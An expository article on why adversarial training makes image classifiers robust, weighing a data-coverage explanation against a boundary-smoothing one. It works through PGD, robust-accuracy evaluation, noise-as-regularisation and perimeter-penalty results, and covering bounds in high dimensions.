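# Does adversarial training work by filling gaps in the training data or by smoothing the decision boundary?

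## What is adversarial training, and what do the two explanations of it say?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs altered to make it fail, each paired with the correct answer. It grew out of research on image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change a network's answer by altering an image so slightly that a person would see no difference. Adversarial training remains among the most effective defences against such alterations.

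Researchers disagree about why adversarial training works. The coverage explanation is that the altered inputs put labelled examples in parts of the input space where the training data had few or none. The smoothing explanation is that the altered inputs make the model's output, or the boundary between its answers, vary less around the existing training examples. The first explanation relies on the word "sparse" and the second on "smooth". Both words have several meanings, and it is hard to weigh the evidence without first distinguishing them.

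### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer stores the photograph as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The small grey images of handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset have 784 dimensions, and the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 have 3,072. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions with different labels meet.

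A two-dimensional example can show most of what matters. Blue dots lie along the horizontal axis from −3 to −1, and orange dots from 1 to 3. Natural data only ever fall on those two stretches. A vertical line through the origin classifies every dot correctly. So does a line through the origin that rises only one unit for every ten it runs to the right, since all the blue dots lie above it and all the orange dots below.

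The tilted line, though, passes within about a tenth of a unit of the nearest dots. If the orange dot at (1, 0) moves up by slightly more than that, the classifier labels it blue. The moved point is an adversarial example, which is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within a chosen distance, epsilon (ε), of a given input. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, as in much of this research, the "ball" on the sheet is a square. With ε = 0.5, the tilted line cuts through the square around every dot, while the vertical line touches none of the squares.

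The tilted line is simplified from a drawing in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* by Tanay and Griffin (2016), who argued that adversarial examples exist where the boundary runs close to the thin surface on which the data lie. They also pointed out that such a drawing is misleading about random changes to an input, which have a fair chance of crossing the line on paper but almost never point straight at the boundary in thousands of dimensions. This is why networks can tolerate random noise and still fail on a much smaller, carefully chosen change.

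### One step of adversarial training

Standard training looks for the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that minimise the average loss over unaltered training examples, where the loss is a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

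$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for the i-th of n training inputs, yᵢ for its correct label, L for the loss, and δᵢ for an alteration of size at most ε. They state the objective for the whole data distribution, which a training run replaces with the average over the examples it has. The inner maximisation searches the perturbation ball around xᵢ for the input with the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that even this input has a low loss. The altered input keeps the original label yᵢ, which is only sensible if ε is too small to change what the image shows.

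Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). In their CIFAR-10 experiments, where each colour value runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a training image, say of a ship, and start from a random point in its perturbation ball by shifting each colour value by some amount between −8 and 8.
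2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Move every value by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Project back into the ball: if a value now differs from the original by more than 8, set the difference to exactly 8. A value that began at 100 stays between 92 and 108.
4. Repeat the climb and the projection until there have been seven climbs.
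5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered image, with the label still "ship", and make an ordinary weight update.

The last move may not lower the min-max objective, because changing the weights also changes which altered image is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, guarantees that it does if the loss function is continuously differentiable and the inner maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues instead observed that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and relied on that.

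The example on the sheet starts with the tilted line and the orange dot at (1, 0), with ε = 0.5. The loss rises fastest up and to the left, so PGD moves to the corner of the square at (0.5, 0.5), and projection keeps it there. The classifier labels this corner blue. The weight update keeps the label orange and turns the line slightly towards the vertical, and enough such updates put the corner on the orange side. We can describe this as adding an orange dot where the training set had none, or as limiting how much the classifier's output can change within half a unit of an existing dot.

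### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the perturbation ball. The tilted line has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5.

The words "strongest attack tried" matter a lot. Computing the true figure for a network is in general NP-hard, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every case. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the inputs that survive. An attack that fails may simply be a poor attack, so the count can only err upwards. (Certified robust accuracy errs the other way: it counts only the inputs for which someone has a proof that no alteration in the ball changes a correct answer.)

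The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows the size of the effect. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*). The same network scored 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

PGD itself can fail badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures to its fixed step size and others to the loss. If a network gives the correct label a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, PGD has no direction to follow, even when the decision boundary is near. They combined four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and ran them on 49 published models. For 13 of these, robust accuracy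 was more than ten percentage points below the published figure. One model fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, and another from 31.4% to zero. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had already found a similar pattern. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, seven worked by depriving the attacker of useful gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, but did not break adversarial training. The paper also lists signs that an attack is too weak, such as random search finding adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, or a one-step attack working better than a multi-step one.

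This matters especially for the smoothing explanation. A method that flattens the loss at the training points may make the model stable around them, or it may only cause attacks that follow the loss's slope to fail. The model would score equally high against a weak attack in both cases.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

The blank paper above and below the row of dots is an off-support region, meaning that natural data never fall there. If one natural dot in ten thousand falls between −3 and −2.9, that stretch is a rare region. If plenty of natural data fall between 1.4 and 1.6 but the training set by chance contains none of them, that stretch is a sampling gap.

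More data affects the three gaps differently. Another 50,000 natural dots would close the sampling gap almost at once and put about five dots in the rare region, but even 50 billion would put none on the blank paper. Adversarial training can put labelled points there from the first step, but only within ε of an existing dot.

Papers differ in what kind of gap in the data they mean. The data sparsity hypothesis in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* (Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) concerns off-support regions. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, reports that adversarial examples commonly turn up in regions of low density. This seems to describe rare regions, but the survey's explanation concerns sampling gaps, because it says models have too few samples there to learn an accurate boundary. Rare regions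 and sampling gaps usually occur together, though a large enough dataset can sample a rare region well.

The line between off-support and rare is also less sharp for photographs than on the sheet. If camera noise follows a bell curve, every possible image has some tiny probability, so strictly speaking no region is off-support. In practice, we can still distinguish regions that a realistic dataset might reach from regions that it never will. It is unclear which kind of region adversarial examples fall in. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, reviewed the competing hypotheses and found no evidence that settled whether adversarial examples lie off the surface formed by natural data.

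### Meanings of "smooth", and why margin is something else

Suppose the classifier on the sheet computes a score f for each point, and labels the point orange when f is positive and blue when f is negative. The boundary is where f is zero.

"Smooth" can mean that f has a small local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest rate at which the output changes with the input near a given point. Over a perturbation ball, this is the largest value of |f(u) − f(v)| / ‖u − v‖ for any two distinct inputs u and v in the ball. "Smooth" can also mean low curvature, where curvature measures how quickly the slope changes. Writers apply the term "curvature" both to the loss surface and to the decision boundary, where it measures how sharply the boundary bends. A steep linear function has no curvature but a large Lipschitz constant, so it is smooth only in the second sense.

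"Smooth" can also mean that the boundary is short or simple, and in this sense adversarial training may well make a model less smooth. If the dots are moved out of their neat row, a straight line might still separate the colours but cut through the corners of some of the squares. Only a line with bends can then pass between the squares without cutting any. Mądry and colleagues drew this picture to explain why robust networks need more capacity, and their experiments support the explanation. When they trained small networks against PGD, the networks learned to give every image the same label, although standard training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers.

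The margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the model classifies differently. A correctly classified input resists every alteration smaller than ε exactly when its margin is at least ε. So robust accuracy more or less measures margin, which is different from all the kinds of smoothness.

Two equally smooth scores can leave different margins, as the two lines on the sheet show. The vertical line is the boundary for the score f = x₁, where x₁ is the horizontal coordinate and x₂ the vertical one. The tilted line is the boundary for f = (0.1x₁ − x₂)/1.005, where the divisor sets the slope of the score to 1. Both scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and no curvature, and both boundaries are straight. Yet the margin at the nearest dot is 1 for the vertical line and about 0.1 for the tilted one. Conversely, a line that wriggles wildly but stays between −0.3 and 0.3 on the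 horizontal axis is long and sharply curved, yet still leaves every dot a margin of at least 0.7.

What connects the two properties is an inequality. If L is the Lipschitz constant of f in the area around an input x, then

$$\text{margin}(x) \;\ge\; \frac{|f(x)|}{L}$$

With more than two labels, as Serban and colleagues explain, the numerator becomes the gap between the winning label's score and a rival's, and L becomes the Lipschitz constant of that gap. The bound is the smallest such ratio over all rivals. A gentle slope therefore protects an input only if the score at that input stays high. Comparing two networks by their Lipschitz constants alone also reveals little, because multiplying every score by 1,000 makes L a thousand times larger without changing any decision or margin. Croce and Hein used this kind of rescaling to restore the gradients PGD had lost on one network. They divided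 the network's outputs by a constant, which changed none of its answers.

Accuracy and a gentle slope do not conflict in principle. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if the classes lie at least 2r apart, some function has a local Lipschitz constant of 1/r within distance r of every data point and yields a classifier with perfect robust accuracy at that radius. On the sheet, r is 1 and the score x₁ is such a function. The theorem guarantees only that the function exists, so training may still end up with the tilted line.

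### Where the two explanations began

Both explanations go back to the first papers on adversarial examples, and in those papers they are not yet rivals.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling at random around an input. Their measurements on MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, fit this description. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable but still left 51% of the answers correct, while alterations chosen to fool the network left none correct with a standard deviation of only about 0.06. They tentatively compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which have probability zero when a real number is picked at random but lie arbitrarily close to every real number. They compared the remedy to hard-negative mining, an older computer vision practice of finding examples a model gets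 wrong and training on more of them. This is an early form of the coverage explanation, though "low-probability" could mean that the pockets are either rare or off-support.

The smoothing explanation also begins in this paper. Szegedy and colleagues presented their main result as the failure of a smoothness assumption, that a network will give nearly the same answer to nearly the same image. They then calculated an upper Lipschitz bound for each layer of AlexNet, a well-known image network. The eight bounds lie between 2.75 and 11, but their product is roughly 790,000. They noted that a large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small one rules them out, and they proposed penalising the bounds during training.

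A year later Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets, and argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, then shifting every input by ε in the worst direction changes the score by εmn. With 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the score changes by 19.6, although no pixel has moved by more than a quarter of its range. On this account adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions, and the direction of the alteration matters more than the exact point. If this is true, it makes the coverage explanation more plausible. One added point in a broad region might correct the model over a large part of it, whereas no finite number of points could fill pockets scattered as densely as the rational numbers.

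Tanay and Griffin objected to the linear account, arguing that the ordinary score grows with the number of inputs just as the adversarial change does, so the ratio between them stays the same. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, a linear classifier became no easier to fool. They also objected to the pockets explanation, because they could see no mechanism that would produce the pockets. A mostly linear network with a badly tilted boundary would fit much of what supporters of both explanations had observed.

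Goodfellow and colleagues also compared adversarial training to active learning, in which a model selects new inputs for a person to label. They wrote that adversarial training replaces the person with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". This is probably the clearest early statement of the coverage explanation, and it also includes the smoothing explanation, because copying a label from a nearby point assumes that the right answer does not change over short distances. In the next paragraph, they described training on every point in the perturbation ball as a way to make a model insensitive to small changes.

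They also tested whether any nearby points would work as well. On adversarial examples made with their one-step method, a network with standard training had an error rate of 89.4%, and adversarial training cut this to 17.9%. Training on randomly altered copies, with the same ε and labels, gave an error rate of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. So it matters a great deal which nearby points are added. The 17.9% figure is less reliable, because it comes from the same weak attack that supplied the training examples. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way, at large ε, had no robustness at all against PGD.

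### What each explanation predicts

If adversarial training works by filling gaps in the data, models should fail most where the training set is thin, extra data in the right places should replace some of the adversarial training, and protection should fade outside the areas that the added points cover. If it works by smoothing the decision boundary, penalizing how fast the output changes around the existing points should give about the same robustness without new points, and extra data should help only to the extent that it makes the model smoother. Every step of ordinary adversarial training both adds a point and flattens the output around an existing one, so telling the two explanations apart requires experiments that change one of these and hold the other fixed.

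## Are filling gaps and smoothing the same operation described twice?

Filling gaps and smoothing are mostly the same operation when perturbations are small, because training on altered inputs then has nearly the same objective as training on the original inputs with a penalty on how fast the loss changes around them. The two differ when the perturbation size ε is large, when the training set is small relative to the input space, and at inputs outside every training example's perturbation ball.

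### Random noise as a smoothness penalty

The oldest version of this equivalence concerns random noise and predates the first papers on adversarial examples by almost two decades. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) studies networks trained with fresh random noise added to each input, while the target output stays the same. This is the simplest form of gap-filling, because it surrounds each training example with points that share its label. Bishop showed that if the noise is small, training on these points acts as a penalty on the network's slope.

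Take a network with one output f(x), a target t and the squared error ½(f(x) − t)². The noise ξ has mean zero and variance η² in each coordinate, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. A Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + \xi\cdot\nabla f(x) + \tfrac12\, \xi^{\top} H(x)\, \xi$$

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the input and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Now put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Every term with a single factor of ξ averages to zero. A product of two noise coordinates averages to η² if they are the same coordinate and to zero otherwise. This leaves

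$$\tfrac12 (f-t)^2 + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\left[\,\|\nabla f\|^2 + (f-t)\,\Delta f\,\right]$$

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives along each coordinate. (Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on the last term, which makes no difference to the result.)

The last term is awkward because it can be negative, so a network could in principle lower this total by bending sharply. Bishop's main step was to get rid of it. Without noise, a sufficiently flexible network does best by outputting the average target at each x, and small noise shifts this optimum only by an amount of order η². At the optimum, then, f − t averages to something of order η², and the awkward term contributes only at order η⁴. To order η², the network therefore minimises

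$$E + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\int \|\nabla f(x)\|^2\, p(x)\, dx$$

where E is the error without noise and p(x) is the density of the data. With the cross-entropy loss, which is more usual for classifiers, the derivation is similar, and the squared slope is divided by f(1 − f), where f is the predicted probability.

The penalty is weighted by the density p(x), so a steep slope adds a lot to it where data are common and almost nothing where they are rare. It is also proportional to η², so halving the noise cuts the penalty to a quarter.

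### Why adversarial alterations press harder

In Bishop's derivation the first-order term disappears because random noise pushes the output up as often as down. An adversary only pushes the loss up, so the first-order term survives. To first order, the loss at an altered input is

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)$$

and the adversary picks the δ of size at most ε that makes the last term largest. The largest value of u · g over all u of size at most 1 is, by definition, the dual norm of g, written ‖g‖\*. Hence

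$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*$$

If ε limits each coordinate separately, the best δ moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If ε limits Euclidean distance, the dual norm is the gradient's Euclidean length.

*On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* (Helland and VanHoudnos, 2021) used this expansion to split adversarial training into a part that positions the decision boundary and a part that smooths the model's output. The paper also noted that with cross-entropy loss, the penalty equals ε times the dual norm of the slope of the correct label's probability, divided by that probability. The same slope therefore incurs a larger penalty where the model is unsure or wrong.

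A linear logistic model can be checked by hand. Its score is w · x, and its loss is log(1 + exp(−y w · x)), where the label y is +1 or −1. Let w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5) and y = +1, and let each coordinate of x change by up to ε = 0.1. At x, the score is 1.5 and the clean loss is 0.201. At the four corners of the box around x, the scores are 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2, and the losses are 0.153, 0.184, 0.220 and 0.263.

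Training on a randomly chosen corner gives an average loss of 0.205, which is 0.004 above the clean loss. Training on the worst corner gives 0.263, which is 0.062 above it, or more than sixteen times as much extra loss. Both formulas predict these numbers fairly well. For the random corner, Bishop's penalty for the cross-entropy loss is 0.0037. For the worst corner, the gradient of the loss is (−0.365, 0.182), so the adversarial penalty is 0.1 × 0.547, or about 0.055, and curvature accounts for most of the remainder. Halving ε to 0.05 cuts the extra loss at the worst corner roughly in half, to 0.029, and cuts the average extra loss over the corners to a quarter, 0.0009. Random filling penalizes the slope at second order in ε and adversarial filling at first order, so the ratio between their extra losses grows as ε shrinks.

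The ratio also grows with the number of dimensions. In Goodfellow and colleagues' 784-pixel linear example, the worst corner changes the score by 19.6, while a random corner typically changes it by only 0.7, because random changes largely cancel and their sum grows with the square root of the number of pixels. This probably explains much of why their randomly altered copies gave almost no protection. The result fits the smoothing explanation well, since the random copies were just as numerous as the adversarial ones but penalized the slope far less. It doesn't refute the coverage explanation, because random copies mostly land where the model is already right and so may have filled gaps that didn't matter.

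### Cases where the equivalence is exact

The expansions above are approximations, but some models have an exact formula. In the logistic example, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss computed after subtracting ε(|w₁| + |w₂|) from the score, for ε of any size. Here the reduced score is 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, which is the score at the worst corner.

*The geometry of adversarial training in binary classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2023) frames the general question as a comparison of two problems. In the first, a model trains on the worst data distribution that an adversary can produce by shifting the original data a limited distance. In the second, the model trains on the original distribution with an added penalty. These correspond closely to the coverage and smoothing explanations, respectively. For linear regression with squared error, the two problems are known to be identical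 under a suitable measure of the shift. The worst-case error is then (root-mean-square error + √ε × a norm of the weights)², where ε sets the limit on the shift.

Their own result covers two-class classifiers of any shape. Let A be the region of input space that the classifier labels 1, with everything outside labelled 0, and count an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Then for every ε,

$$\text{robust error}(A) = \text{clean error}(A) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$$

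where ε Per_ε(A) is the share of data that the classifier labels correctly but that lie less than ε from the other side of the boundary. Put this way, the identity is close to bookkeeping. An adversary succeeds either because the answer was already wrong or because the margin was too small.

The interesting part is the shape of the second term. The correctly labelled points near the boundary form a strip, with class 0 on the outside and class 1 on the inside, and the strip extends ε to each side. If ε is small, the share of data on one side is about ε times the length of the boundary times the density of that side's class. Adding both sides and dividing by ε gives

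$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A) \;\to\; \int_{\partial A} \rho(x)\, dS$$

where ∂A is the boundary, dS is an element of its length (or of its surface area, in more than two dimensions), and ρ is the density of all the data, both classes together. On the coverage explanation, the strip matters because labelled copies of the points in it spill over the boundary. On the smoothing explanation, it matters because its size measures the boundary's length. Both are descriptions of the same integral.

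*Adversarial Classification* (García Trillos and Murray, 2020) had earlier linked small perturbations to this density-weighted length. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) then proved the limit for a wide class of densities. Where the densities jump, the weight is more complicated and can depend on which way the boundary faces. The paper also showed that, under a mild regularity condition, the best robust classifier approaches a Bayes classifier as ε shrinks to zero. A Bayes classifier gives each point whichever label is more common there. If there are several, the robust classifier approaches one with the smallest weighted boundary.

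### What the penalty does to a boundary in a thin region

It is therefore only roughly right to say that adversarial training shortens the boundary, because the penalty on length is smaller where data are sparse. A stretch of boundary one unit long adds ε to the penalty where the density is 1, but 0.01ε where the density is 0.01. A detour through the sparse region would add a twentieth as much as the direct route through the dense one, even if it were five times as long.

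The pull towards thin data is easy to see in one dimension. Suppose the classifier labels everything left of a threshold b as class 1. García Trillos and Murray showed that the best robust threshold satisfies

$$w_1\rho_1(b-\varepsilon) = w_0\rho_0(b+\varepsilon)$$

where w₁ and w₀ are the shares of the two classes and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are their densities. Moving the threshold slightly to the right makes the class 1 points at b − ε safe and exposes the class 0 points at b + ε, so at the optimum these must balance. Let both classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −1 for class 1 and +1 for class 0, and let class 1 be twice as common. The condition then gives b = ln 2 / (2(1 − ε)).

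Without an adversary, the threshold is at 0.35, and with ε = 0.5 it moves to 0.69. Total density falls between these points, so the threshold moves to where data is sparser. Robust error drops from 27.9% to 27.0%, while clean error rises from 14.5% to 15.7%.

In more dimensions the boundary's curvature matters too. For the problem with the density-weighted penalty, which moves the boundary by the same amount as an adversary to first order in ε, García Trillos and Murray derived the condition

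$$w_1\rho_1 - w_0\rho_0 = \varepsilon\left(\nabla\rho\cdot\nu + \rho\,\kappa\right)$$

at every point of the boundary. Here ν is the direction pointing straight out of the class 1 region, and κ is the sum of the boundary's curvatures. The left side is zero for a Bayes classifier. On the right, the first term moves the boundary downhill in density and the second straightens it.

Every term in this condition is proportional to the amount of data. If both classes became a hundred times rarer throughout some neighbourhood, in the same proportions, the condition and the best boundary there would not change, because the smoothing pressure and the opposing pull of the labels would both be a hundred times weaker. For classifiers of unlimited flexibility, a rare region is therefore no harder than a common one as long as the training set samples it well. It becomes a problem when it is also a sampling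 gap, because the training set then has only a handful of points, or none, from which to estimate both sides of the equation. In an off-support region every term is zero, so any boundary satisfies the condition. Bungert and Stinson's limit theorem excludes such regions by assuming that the density stays above some positive value everywhere.

### How far the boundary moves

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) bounded the distance between the best robust classifier and the Bayes classifier. The distance is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners.

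Corners make a difference because rounding them off shortens the boundary while adding little classification error. In two dimensions, cutting a corner back by a distance r shortens the boundary by about r, which lowers the adversarial error by about εr. It also mislabels a patch of area about r², within which the two class densities differ by about r, and this raises the error by about r³. The two effects balance when r is about √ε.

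The best earlier bound was of order ε^(1/(d + 2)), where d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that is about 0.999, so the bound was useless for images. In the new bounds, the exponent of ε doesn't depend on d, but the constant still grows with d, roughly in proportion for smooth boundaries. So with unlimited data and a small ε, smoothing changes an accurate boundary only modestly. A large loss of clean accuracy would have to come from something else, such as a large ε, too little data, or a model that can't represent the required boundary.

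### Where the equivalence stops

The slope penalty uses only the slope at the training point, so it can miss how the loss changes further out in the ball. In the logistic example with ε = 0.6, the first-order formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.53, but the true value is 0.85. Multiplying the weights by ten makes the error much larger without changing any of the model's decisions. The score at x becomes 15 and the loss there is almost flat, so the formula gives a rise in loss of about 0.000006 under attack. The true rise is 3.05, because the worst corner is on the wrong side of the boundary. This flatness can also defeat gradient attacks, and anyone who trains a network with a gradient or curvature penalty needs to rule it out.

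The weighted-length description also fails when ε is large. In the bell-curve example, the best threshold goes to infinity as ε approaches 1, and the classifier ends up giving every input the more common label. The 2021 preprint of Bungert and colleagues' paper has a simpler example, with one data point at −1 labelled 0 and another at +1 labelled 1. Once ε exceeds 1, their perturbation balls overlap and every classifier has a robust error of at least one half. When ε is between 1 and 2, one of the best classifiers assigns label 1 only to the point +1. The identity for robust error still holds, but it now has little to do with a short or smooth boundary. The coverage description does no better, because adversarial training now puts contradictory labels on the same points.

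The identity also holds for a finite training set, where ρ consists of isolated spikes at the training points, but the penalty then only counts correctly labelled training points with margins below ε. For the blue and orange dots with ε = 0.5, the penalty is zero for both the vertical line and the wriggling one. Bungert and colleagues proved that, for Euclidean distance, at least one of the best robust classifiers always has a fairly smooth boundary, even with finite data. Their theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a classifier.

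With enough samples the spikes come to resemble a continuous density, but for arbitrary classifiers the number needed may be impractically large. The finite-sample guarantee of Morris and colleagues requires up to about 1/ε³ᵈ samples. With ε = 0.1, that is a million in two dimensions and a one followed by 9,216 zeros in 3,072 dimensions. They suspect that about 1/εᵈ would be enough, which is still far too many for images. Both figures are for a guarantee, so real problems may need far fewer. But the classifier in this theorem labels only the sampled points, so the theorem doesn't show what happens between them.

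Restricting the classifier greatly reduces the amount of data needed. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. For these networks, the sample size has to grow only slightly faster than 1/ε² as ε shrinks, whatever the dimension. In the limit, the trained network is as accurate as this kind of network can be. Among equally accurate networks, it minimises the average dual norm of the input gradient, weighted by data density, plus a measure of the network's complexity.

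The complexity term comes from weight decay, and the proof requires it to be about as strong as the adversarial term. So at least in this theorem, the adversarial term isn't the only source of smoothness between the training points. The theorem also assumes a positive density everywhere, and its objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses. Lunk and colleagues still found the predicted effect in much deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a small ε made the input gradients considerably smaller while keeping clean accuracy close to that of standard training.

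Neither description covers inputs more than ε from every training example. Adversarial training never places a point there, and the penalty computed from the training set has no term for them. The model's predictions on them depend on its architecture, weight decay and the path that training happened to take. Even perfect robustness at every training example therefore guarantees nothing about a test image that far from the training set.

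## Can the added points cover enough of the input space?

The added points cannot cover the input space. A 200-epoch run on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 uses about 10 million altered images, but one general guarantee that relies on filling the space with points requires about 10³⁷⁰⁰. Adversarially trained networks still resist many attacks on test images that are not near any training point. The network must therefore extend the added points' labels to a far larger region than the points occupy.

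### Balls around the training points

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models natural data as lying on a k-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional space. The dots on the sheet lie on such a surface, with k = 1 and d = 2. The difference d − k, called the codimension, is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. An adversary may start anywhere on the surface and move up to ε in any direction, so a robust classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the surface. Adversarial training adds labelled points only inside the balls of radius ε around the original training points.

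On the sheet, a modest number of balls fills most of the tube, but with many directions off the surface, a modest number is no longer enough. A point at height h above the surface and sideways distance s from the nearest training point is inside that training point's ball only if h² + s² ≤ ε². In high codimension, nearly all of the tube's volume lies close to its outer edge, where h is almost ε, so s must be close to 0 for the ball to contain the point. With a codimension of 500 and ε = 1, half of the tube's volume has h above 0.9986, and at that height a ball extends only 0.05 sideways.

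For Euclidean distance, and for ε small enough that the tube doesn't run into itself, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that

$$\text{share of the tube inside the balls} \;\le\; \frac{n\,\omega_d\,\varepsilon^{d}}{V\,\omega_{d-k}\,\varepsilon^{d-k}}$$

where n is the number of training points, V is the k-dimensional volume of the surface, and ωₘ is the volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius 1. The top of the fraction is the volume of n balls that don't overlap, and the bottom is the least volume the tube can have. With n fixed, the bound goes to zero as the codimension grows.

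They tested this on a synthetic dataset with two flat squares, one for each class, 20 units on a side and 2 units apart. A grid of 450 training points put every point of the squares within 1 unit of a training point. With ε = 1, the formula limits coverage of the tube to at most 29% at codimension 10 and at most 0.7% at codimension 500. A denser grid of 6,498 points raises the limit at codimension 500 to only 10%.

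Robustness fell much less than the covered volume did. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, averaged accuracy over a range of attack sizes. Adversarial training scored 0.94 at codimension 10 and 0.87 at codimension 500, where the bound on the covered volume is about 42 times smaller. Both accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because they used only the one-step attack and a repeated version of it. Even so, the network seems to have classified most of the tube correctly, although the balls covered very little of it.

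### Labelling more space with the same points

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. It uses no added points, yet on the two squares it needs fewer training points than the balls do.

Let δ be the largest distance from any point of the squares to the nearest training point of the same class. An input at height ε above a square is then up to √(ε² + δ²) from a training point with the right label. A ball can have a radius of at most 1 before it meets the balls of the other class, so the balls guarantee the right answer only if √(ε² + δ²) ≤ 1. The nearest-neighbour rule only needs the right training point to be closer than the other square, which is 2 − ε away. The two conditions simplify to

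$$\delta \le \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ (balls)}, \qquad \delta \le 2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\ \text{ (nearest neighbour)}$$

The grid of 450 points has δ = 1, so the balls guarantee nothing beyond the squares, while the nearest-neighbour rule is safe up to ε = 0.75. The number of points needed grows as 1/δᵏ, where k is the dimension of the surface, so the gap between the two methods widens quickly as k increases. At ε = 0.5, covering the surface with balls takes 2.7 times as many points as the nearest-neighbour rule when the surface is two-dimensional, and about 900,000 times as many when it is 28-dimensional.

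This theorem assumes that a learner may classify points outside the balls in any way. Real networks don't behave that badly, so the theorem limits what the added points can guarantee but is weak evidence about what adversarial training achieves. The experiments support the same conclusion, though. Nearest neighbour with 450 points was right at every attack size and codimension tested, while adversarial training with 6,498 points was less robust.

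The comparison on real images provides weaker evidence. On MNIST with ε = 0.5, nearest neighbour kept 78% accuracy on altered digits that reduced the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues to 0%, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had designed those alterations to fool the network. When they instead moved digits away from neighbours with the right label and towards neighbours with other labels, nearest neighbour failed and the network did not. Some of these digits had started to look like the wrong digit to a person too.

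In their 2019 paper, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tried to give adversarial training the same advantage by replacing the ball of radius ε around each training point with a Voronoi cell, the set of all points closer to that training point than to any other. The cells don't overlap, so training never puts contradictory labels on the same point, and nobody has to choose ε. In practice, they checked only the ten nearest training points in each of the other classes and stopped the attack when its next step would have come closer to one of these than to the original image.

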